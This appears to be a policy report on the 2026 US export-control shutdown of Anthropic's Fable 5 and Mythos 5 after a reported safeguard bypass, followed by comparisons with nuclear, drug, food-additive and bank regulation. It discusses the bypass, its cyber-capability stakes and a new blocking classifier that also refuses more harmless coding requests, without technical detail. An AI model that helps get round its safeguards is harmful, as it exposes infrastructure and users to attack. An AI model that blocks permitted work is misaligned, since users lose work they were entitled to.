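Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was open only to a few partners doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

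Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Tense calls between Anthropic and senior officials followed. A White House official later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ...", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of one potential bypass.

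The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Bloomberg obtained a copy, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees and would also have covered the British testers at AISI who had examined Fable before its launch.

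Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

### The terms of the models' return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Lutnick did not mention Fable. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

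Lutnick attached conditions in a letter seen by Reuters, writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. No statute required Anthropic to make these promises, but breaking one could lead to another export order. The government therefore has more leverage to enforce these promises than those in the White House accord or in Anthropic's own safety policy.

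Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and prompt warning of any significant new bypass.

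### Treating access as an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in an article on Mondaq. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's export regulations, lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed letter". It suited an emergency because the department could send it to one company, with immediate effect, without first consulting the public on a general rule.

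Export controls have covered software and technical data for decades. They can apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there may count as a "deemed export". But these rules are based on something passing from one party to another. Fable's users sent requests to a hosted model and got answers back, and nobody received a copy of the model.

The Commerce Department had previously taken a narrower view of its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the supplier did not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. Congress would hardly need to pass it if the department already had that power. The letter was new in two other ways. It treated the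 model itself as the controlled item, whereas a January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and it used a provision aimed at particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Lifting the controls may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the government could claim the same powers again, and the next company still wouldn't know whether it has them.

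The export order was also poorly suited to the danger. If Larkspur's developer received such a letter and could check its users' nationality, it could lawfully keep serving Americans. An American criminal could then keep using Larkspur against an American utility. The order took Fable off the market completely only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality, and a company that expects a similar order now has a reason to build that check.

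### What remains disputed

The most important disagreement is about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Mayer Brown, press reports described a way to reach the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic confirmed that Fable had identified several software flaws and had produced code showing how to exploit one of them. But it described the flaws it first reviewed as minor and already known.

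Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could check it fairly easily because the other models were already available.

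Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one researcher who saw Amazon's work rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the work defensive research.

Some reporting suggested that officials may also have acted because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. That would make export law a much more natural choice and the Amazon report less important. However, Hoefer notes that the account came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders can't tell which concern mattered most.

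### CAISI's part in the decision

CAISI was well placed to judge the dispute because it had apparently tested the model only days before the shutdown. Officials also reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the office was only peripherally involved. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes people with access to the president competing for influence. They included former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

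Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order, but according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. This account of private discussions is second-hand, and CAISI might have had more influence than the people talking to reporters knew. Still, there is no public evidence that CAISI recommended the shutdown.

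Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House, though they may have reached that view only after the order. Anthropic's account is the only public one because CAISI could no longer publish its assessments.

### Anthropic's two objections

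Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also said that recalling models over every narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

The first claim was consistent with the company's earlier requests. On 10 June, two days before the letter, chief executive Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. By taking this position, Anthropic also conceded a large part of the case for binding limits while it was being harmed by one. It could still oppose any particular statute by arguing that the process was not fair or clear enough.

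Anthropic's claim about halting releases depends on what standard the government was applying. If one narrow bypass was enough to block a model, Anthropic was probably right, because GAO had bypassed the safeguards of all four chatbots it tested that spring. But officials did not stick to that standard. They let Fable return with a classifier that still missed the known technique in a small fraction of cases, and they later approved a rival's model. Anthropic's argument works well against a rule that safeguards must never fail, but Lutnick had not announced that rule or any other.

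Hoefer describes two standards the government could have used. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. Under a capability-based standard, they restrict a model because it has a sensitive ability, whether or not other models have it. Suppose a bypass gets Larkspur to map a water utility's network, and three older models will do the same. Officials using the incremental-risk standard would not restrict Larkspur, because it adds nothing to what a criminal can already do, while those using the capability-based standard would restrict all four models.

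Hoefer finds serious arguments for both standards. Controlling something available everywhere creates burdens and protects nobody, but a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late, since an ability that has spread can't be recalled. A capability-based standard is also easier to administer because officials don't have to track every other model. The order of 12 June fits neither standard well. According to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass gave attackers no new options, and the government left on the market the other models that could do the same things.

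The best defence of the order is that Fable had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than those models did. Haiku 4.5 has no exceptional hacking ability, whereas Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A small gap in Fable's safeguards might therefore have been an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no such ability and had only got harmless requests through that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Officials acting within a day or so could not have been sure of that, but they could have asked CAISI to check.

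Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. Governments could use a shared scale to set a threshold, but officials would need to examine it closely because a high score could shut down models made by the companies drafting it.

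### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, but at the government's request it began with a small group of customers. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had reportedly raised concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI described a smaller government role in public, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

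OpenAI's safety policy did not require government approval of customers. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest model in the series, had not crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It also objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default, saying the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

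The administration reportedly approved the general release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the models the next day. The request had delayed the release by 13 days without a statute, a licence requirement or a published finding. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

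### A review under unpublished rules

The executive order had given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that other developers did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

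Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. During the review, developers would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

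Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This helps keep companies from testing one model and releasing another, but it leaves little time for repairs. If Larkspur's developer submitted the model a month before launch and testers found a fault that took four months to fix, the developer would have to choose between a long delay and a release that officials had reason to oppose.

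Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, partly because it hides from attackers which abilities the government fears most. There seems to be less reason to keep a company from knowing whether its model is covered. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the government keep the classified tests, that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

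### Whether refusal is a real option

The review is legally voluntary, because no statute penalises a developer for declining it. Many observers doubt that this matters much. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a review backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The former Trump adviser Dean Ball calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Neil Chilson, another former White House adviser, compared it to a sword of Damocles over every lab, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

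Fear of an export order can lead a developer to comply with a government request even if no official threatens one. If holding Larkspur back for two weeks would cost its developer $20 million and an export order would cost $200 million, complying is cheaper when refusing raises the chance of an order by more than 10 percentage points (20 ÷ 200). The developer doesn't know the actual increase, and after the order against Anthropic it might well guess 25 points. It would then give up as much as $50 million to stay on good terms with the government.

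A statutory penalty can produce the same pressure, but it applies to conduct the law defines, so a company can tell which demands it may refuse. Under an implied threat, Larkspur's developer would rationally accept any demand costing less than $50 million, including one unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, worries that officials could secretly require changes to models' outputs or favour one company over another, and that the secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect. It gives no example of this in a model review and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

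OpenAI, however, called its cooperation voluntary, and it had its own reasons to help, such as influencing the new framework and avoiding blame for an attack. The order against Anthropic also did not punish a refusal to be tested. The company had given the government access to Fable before launch, and the White House official complained about its response to the bypass. Joining the review therefore does not guarantee that a developer will avoid an order. The best evidence that the review is optional would be a developer that declined a request and released its model without retaliation. OpenAI and Google both cooperated, so neither case provides that evidence.

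### What the case shows about binding limits

The order changed Anthropic's behaviour. Although Anthropic considered the reported bypass harmless, in under three weeks it built a new classifier, accepted more false alarms and promised the government greater access. It might have fixed the bypass anyway, since it had the staff and a reputation to protect, but it probably would not have made all those concessions over a finding it regarded as minor. This supports the view that a public authority sometimes needs power over a developer that disagrees with it.

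The case also weakens the argument for leaving limits out of the law to avoid heavy-handed regulation. The United States had no licensing statute for AI models, and its president had just ruled out creating one through his review. Yet officials used an old power within hours of becoming alarmed. Without rules written in advance, American developers may realistically face orders drawn up in an afternoon. The lack of a statute did not protect Anthropic, which had no published test to pass and no agreed procedure for appealing to the officials who had shut it down.

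But the order is poor evidence that legal power makes tests matter. Thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the government, seem to have influenced the order less than one report that a chief executive brought to the White House. The Commerce Department had the power in June to enforce a response to a finding, yet its own testing office had little influence. Hoefer says a published standard linking particular findings to particular restrictions was missing. If a statute let officials block models without such a standard, the same thing could happen again.

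The order also did considerable harm if Anthropic was right about the bypass. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, and allies learned that the US government could cut them off without warning. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when it became unavailable. Several European politicians took the episode as a reason to depend less on American technology, which could eventually reduce the US government's leverage over how other countries use AI.

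Acting first was still more defensible here than in many cases, because Anthropic hosted the models and could switch them back on. The government could correct a mistaken shutdown in weeks, but nobody could have undone the damage from a successful attack on a power grid. This justifies a short pause while CAISI checks the evidence, but not withholding the reasons, and the justification weakens each day the restriction continues after the testers have reported.

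The administration did not turn the June order into a general rule. When Trump signed the accord with AI companies in September, he said they were "really going to be policing each other" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). The Commerce Department still has the powers Lutnick used, but Larkspur's developer could not know whether seven successful attacks in twenty attempts would lead officials to use them.

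## How other safety-critical sectors turn findings into limits

An American nuclear reactor's licence lists the readings that oblige its operator to shut it down. Drug companies, food manufacturers and banks also work under rules that tie official action to a finding or a measurement, and some of those rules are more than sixty years old. The record of these rules bears on the least supported premise in the case for binding limits, that legal power can make companies respond to bad results at acceptable cost. The chemical industry tried to manage without such power, and researchers have measured the results.

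### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at one company hurt careful companies too. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

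The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much, so one company might redesign a production line while another used less office paper. Companies graded themselves every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time of the study it had not expelled any for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Anthropic's safety roadmap has the same basic design.

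King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories had been reporting their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987, before the programme began. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept a factory from scoring badly just because it was large or made a product that is hard to make cleanly.

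The companies that joined were dirtier on average than comparable companies that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. After the programme began, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left after 1990, so that test had limited power to detect a difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

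Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a larger effect in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which used data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Using a statistical method meant to correct for the kind of company that chooses to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of that decline.

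King and Lenox suggest that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones by how they responded to criticism, and let a company facing a lawsuit cite its membership as proof of good practice. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The programme may well have protected the industry's reputation without making its factories any cleaner.

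The association later added outside auditors, as critics had long wanted. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions kept falling at the same rate after certification began in 2005, and stayed higher than non-members'. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covered 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, these results are discouraging for the White House accord, which also relies on outside assessors.

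The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of companies involved. One chemical company among hundreds could go unnoticed, but the few companies that build frontier models are well known, and the public would connect a scandal with the company responsible. AI developers may therefore feel more pressure than an obscure solvent manufacturer did. But anyone could look up a factory's reported emissions, and there is no comparable public record of how often each model helps with an attack.

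### INPO and the regulator behind it

In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

INPO has much more leverage than the chemical association had. It describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each site and give it a numerical rating that affects the owner's insurance costs. If a member does not respond to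 a serious problem, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. INPO keeps its reports confidential so staff will talk frankly, but if it learns a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

The NRC can shut down a reactor, and Rees considered this threat important. King and Lenox quote his description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also pointed out that INPO had few members to watch and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. Unlike Larkspur's developer, a company that spent an extra month on repairs did not have to fear losing its customers to a faster rival.

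American reactors have performed well under INPO. At the end of 2024, the typical reactor was producing more than 93% of its possible output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were close to their lowest levels ever. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, wrote in a presentation that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

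The history of the badly run Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly peer pressure can work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) credits INPO with forcing out the two top executives of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO's own chronology of the plant, which a senior Philadelphia Electric executive sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988), is less flattering to INPO.

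INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant their lowest rating, and INPO's president told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". INPO raised the rating by one grade in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Staff later described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional, had reported the sleeping to the company's managers and, when nothing changed, to the NRC.

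INPO had been right about the plant for more than two years but could not change it. The insurer was entitled to INPO's reports from November 1984, but the chronology records no action by the insurer. INPO did not ask the company to show the chronology to the NRC's leaders until January 1988, nine months after the shutdown. The NRC was also slow, criticising the plant's management in June 1986 but leaving the plant open. But once the NRC closed the plant, the company needed its agreement to restart the reactors, and the company replaced managers, hired outsiders and retrained its operators.

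AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which helps its members coordinate on managing risk. Lawfare reports that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, but that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about such bodies, arguing in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that they can draw on expertise that governments lack. INPO's example supports that view, since its inspectors understood Peach Bottom very well. An AI version would probably produce good findings too, but without a regulator able to stop the work, it would have trouble getting a company to obey them while it was racing competitors.

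### Limits in a reactor's licence

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a rule that dates from 1968, requires every reactor licence to include a set of limits. The NRC therefore does not have to decide from scratch each time whether a reading justifies a shutdown. The operator proposes the limits, based on the safety analysis it submitted with its application, and the NRC can add others.

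Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside the reactor. If the operator exceeds one, it must shut the reactor down, tell the NRC, find the cause and wait for permission to restart. The operator must also set automatic protective devices to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. The licence also lists "limiting conditions for operation", which are the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the plant safely. If a backup pump fails, for example, the operator must either shut down or follow a remedy that the licence already allows. The rule requires regular tests and calibration to check whether the plant meets these conditions.

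The numbers come from engineering analysis. In an example from the NRC, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and that figure becomes the limit in the licence. One plant's specifications, in the NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, also set deadlines. If the operator can't meet a condition or use an approved remedy, they require it to go straight to hot shutdown and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours.

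A mandatory shutdown can itself be dangerous. The NRC's *Issue 59* analysis considered a plant whose emergency cooling is partly out of order. Shutting down might interrupt the reactor's normal water supply, which is when the operator would need the emergency cooling. NRC data recorded 39 losses of this supply in 66 reactor-years, or almost 0.6 per reactor-year. If the repair takes three days, the chance of a loss while the plant keeps running is about 0.5% (0.6 × 3 ÷ 365). If shutting down had a 2% chance of causing the same loss, repairing the equipment while the plant runs would be safer on this measure. The licence can allow for this by approving a remedy in advance. A similar problem arises when a government withdraws an AI model that security teams are using.

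Licence limits also depend on inspections. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down for inspection. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, which draws on the NRC inspector general's report. Workers who checked the reactor the following February found that leaking fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel vessel. An automatic trigger could not help while the officials' delay left the damage unmeasured. The Project on Government Oversight had complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do its job.

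A limit on a model's hacking ability would be much harder to justify than a limit on pressure. Engineers know roughly how much pressure a vessel can withstand, and that 1,400 is more dangerous than 1,300. Nobody has a comparable theory of what happens to water utilities when Larkspur's score rises from seven attacks in twenty to eight. The rules about equipment carry over to AI better. A regulator could require Larkspur's developer to block all requests about industrial control systems within 30 minutes if the filter that screens them stops working. It is far easier to check whether the filter is running than to measure how dangerous the model would be without it.

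### Thirty days to stop a drug trial

Before a company gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing its animal test results, manufacturing details and plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also impose a hold while the trial is running.

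FDA regulations list the grounds for a hold. The agency can stop an early trial if it would expose people to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators are unqualified, if the information prepared for them is misleading, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. It can also stop later trials, which test whether the drug works, if their design is clearly inadequate. The trigger is discretionary, but officials must base a hold on one of the listed grounds.

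The FDA can impose a hold on a clinical trial by telephone, but must then explain it in writing within 30 days. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency is supposed to try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to respond, and the trial can't start or resume until the agency agrees. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 did not include the kind of explanation the FDA must give for a hold.

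The FDA uses the opposite default for new drugs, which cannot go on sale until the agency approves them. A 1938 law had allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the manufacturer Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the application, found it incomplete, and each time the company sent more data the 60 days started again. She was still asking questions in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress made FDA approval a requirement for all new drugs.

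Thalidomide also changed the rules on trials. While Kelsey was holding up the drug's sale, Merrell gave it to more than a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research, and they passed it to about 20,000 patients. The company needed no permission for this. Congress's response left a fairly permissive rule for small trials and a strict one for general sale, which makes sense because a mistake in a trial of 30 people harms far fewer people than a mistake in a drug sold in pharmacies.

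Most new trial applications go ahead without a hold, so the system doesn't paralyse research. One serious limit is that the FDA depends on the people running a trial to report results that should stop it. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough to halt the trial under the trial's own protocol, and that the researchers had not stopped or promptly told the agency. It put human gene therapy trials at the university's institute on hold in January 2000, four months after his death.

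An AI release is more like the sale of a drug than like a first trial. Larkspur could reach millions of users on its first day, and the people at risk, including customers of vulnerable water utilities, have not agreed to take part. A developer of a hosted model could start with a small group, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but an open-weight release has no such first stage. Drug trials also have an easier scientific task. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints, the outcomes used to judge a drug in a trial. Some of Larkspur's users will also look for ways to get dangerous help from it, whereas patients do not try to make a drug more harmful.

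### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress tried to remove official judgement from one question of food safety. The Delaney Clause prohibits the FDA from treating a food additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits. The trigger is almost purely automatic, because once the FDA accepts the finding, it cannot lawfully allow the additive. Congress wrote a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

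In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5% saccharin, far more than people consume. The FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Diabetics, dieters and soft-drink companies protested, and within the year Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It renewed the suspension repeatedly. Scientists eventually found that high doses damage the rat's bladder through a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

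Congress suspended the ban because saccharin was popular and had no substitute. Nobody yet knew that the tumours depended on features of the rat's bladder, so that finding does not show that Congress was right or that the clause was foolish. Had the tumours also appeared in people, the suspension would have been a serious mistake. An automatic rule on AI models would face the same political pressure the first time it stopped a model that millions of people were already using.

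The clause also grew stricter as detection methods improved, although its wording did not change. When Congress passed it in 1958, chemists could usually detect substances in food at around one part per million. Over the following decades they learned to detect one part per billion and sometimes much less. They could therefore find carcinogens in more foods, even though the food had not become more dangerous, and the law made no allowance for amounts too small to matter.

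In the 1980s the FDA tried to create its own exception for trivial risks so that it could keep two colourings used in cosmetics, although they had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at one in 9 million for the first colouring and one in 19 billion for the second. At that rate, if all 240 million or so Americans of the time had used the second colouring all their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause contained no exception for trivial risks. In 1992 another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

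For pesticides, the strict rule could even raise the total risk. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described a "Delaney paradox". The clause could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use because regulators had not yet reviewed it. Congress corrected the rule in 1996, after 38 years and two lost court cases. It took pesticide residues out of the clause and substituted a standard of "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm.

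An automatic ban can also go unenforced for decades, as happened with Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye in cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but left it in food, although the finding made a ban mandatory for both uses. The agency revoked permission for food and swallowed medicines only in January 2025, after campaign groups had petitioned it in 2022, and gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply. It imposed the ban even though it said that the tumours came from a hormonal process specific to rats and that the evidence did not show a danger to people.

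An AI law could repeat the detection problem if it prohibited any model that *ever* succeeds at a particular attack. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated water utility once in every 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who run 20 attempts have a 2% chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.999²⁰). If computing becomes cheaper and they run 2,000 attempts, the chance is about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The same model would probably pass the first test and fail the second.

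But better AI testing differs from better chemistry because an ability that evaluators bring out with more effort may be one that real attackers can use, whereas a trace of dye remains harmless after a laboratory detects it. If a criminal can also make 2,000 attempts, the stricter result is the correct one. A legislature that wanted to avoid the Delaney problem would have to specify how much effort evaluators should assume attackers will make, and somebody would have to revise that figure as attacks became easier.

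### Bank capital and late warnings

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses far larger. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which obliges supervisors to take a series of automatic steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Banks must meet several capital ratios, the simplest of which is capital divided by total assets.

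| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No corrective action |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some risky kinds of funding |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as raising capital, a merger or new managers |
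| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Closure or takeover within 90 days, unless regulators agree that another course is better |

The early steps are mild enough that a supervisor can take them without being certain the bank will fail. The later steps protect supervisors from their own optimism and from lobbying by the bank. Because the bank knows the consequences beforehand, it also has a reason to raise money before its ratio falls too far.

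The 2008 financial crisis showed that capital can be a late indicator of a bank's trouble. *Bank Regulation*, a 2011 review by the Government Accountability Office, found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, those losses were similar to losses from failed banks that had never gone through it. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear well before its capital falls, so by the time the ratio drops below a threshold, it may be too late to save the bank. Supervisors had often noticed problems earlier and had the discretion to act, but they used it inconsistently. The review recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers.

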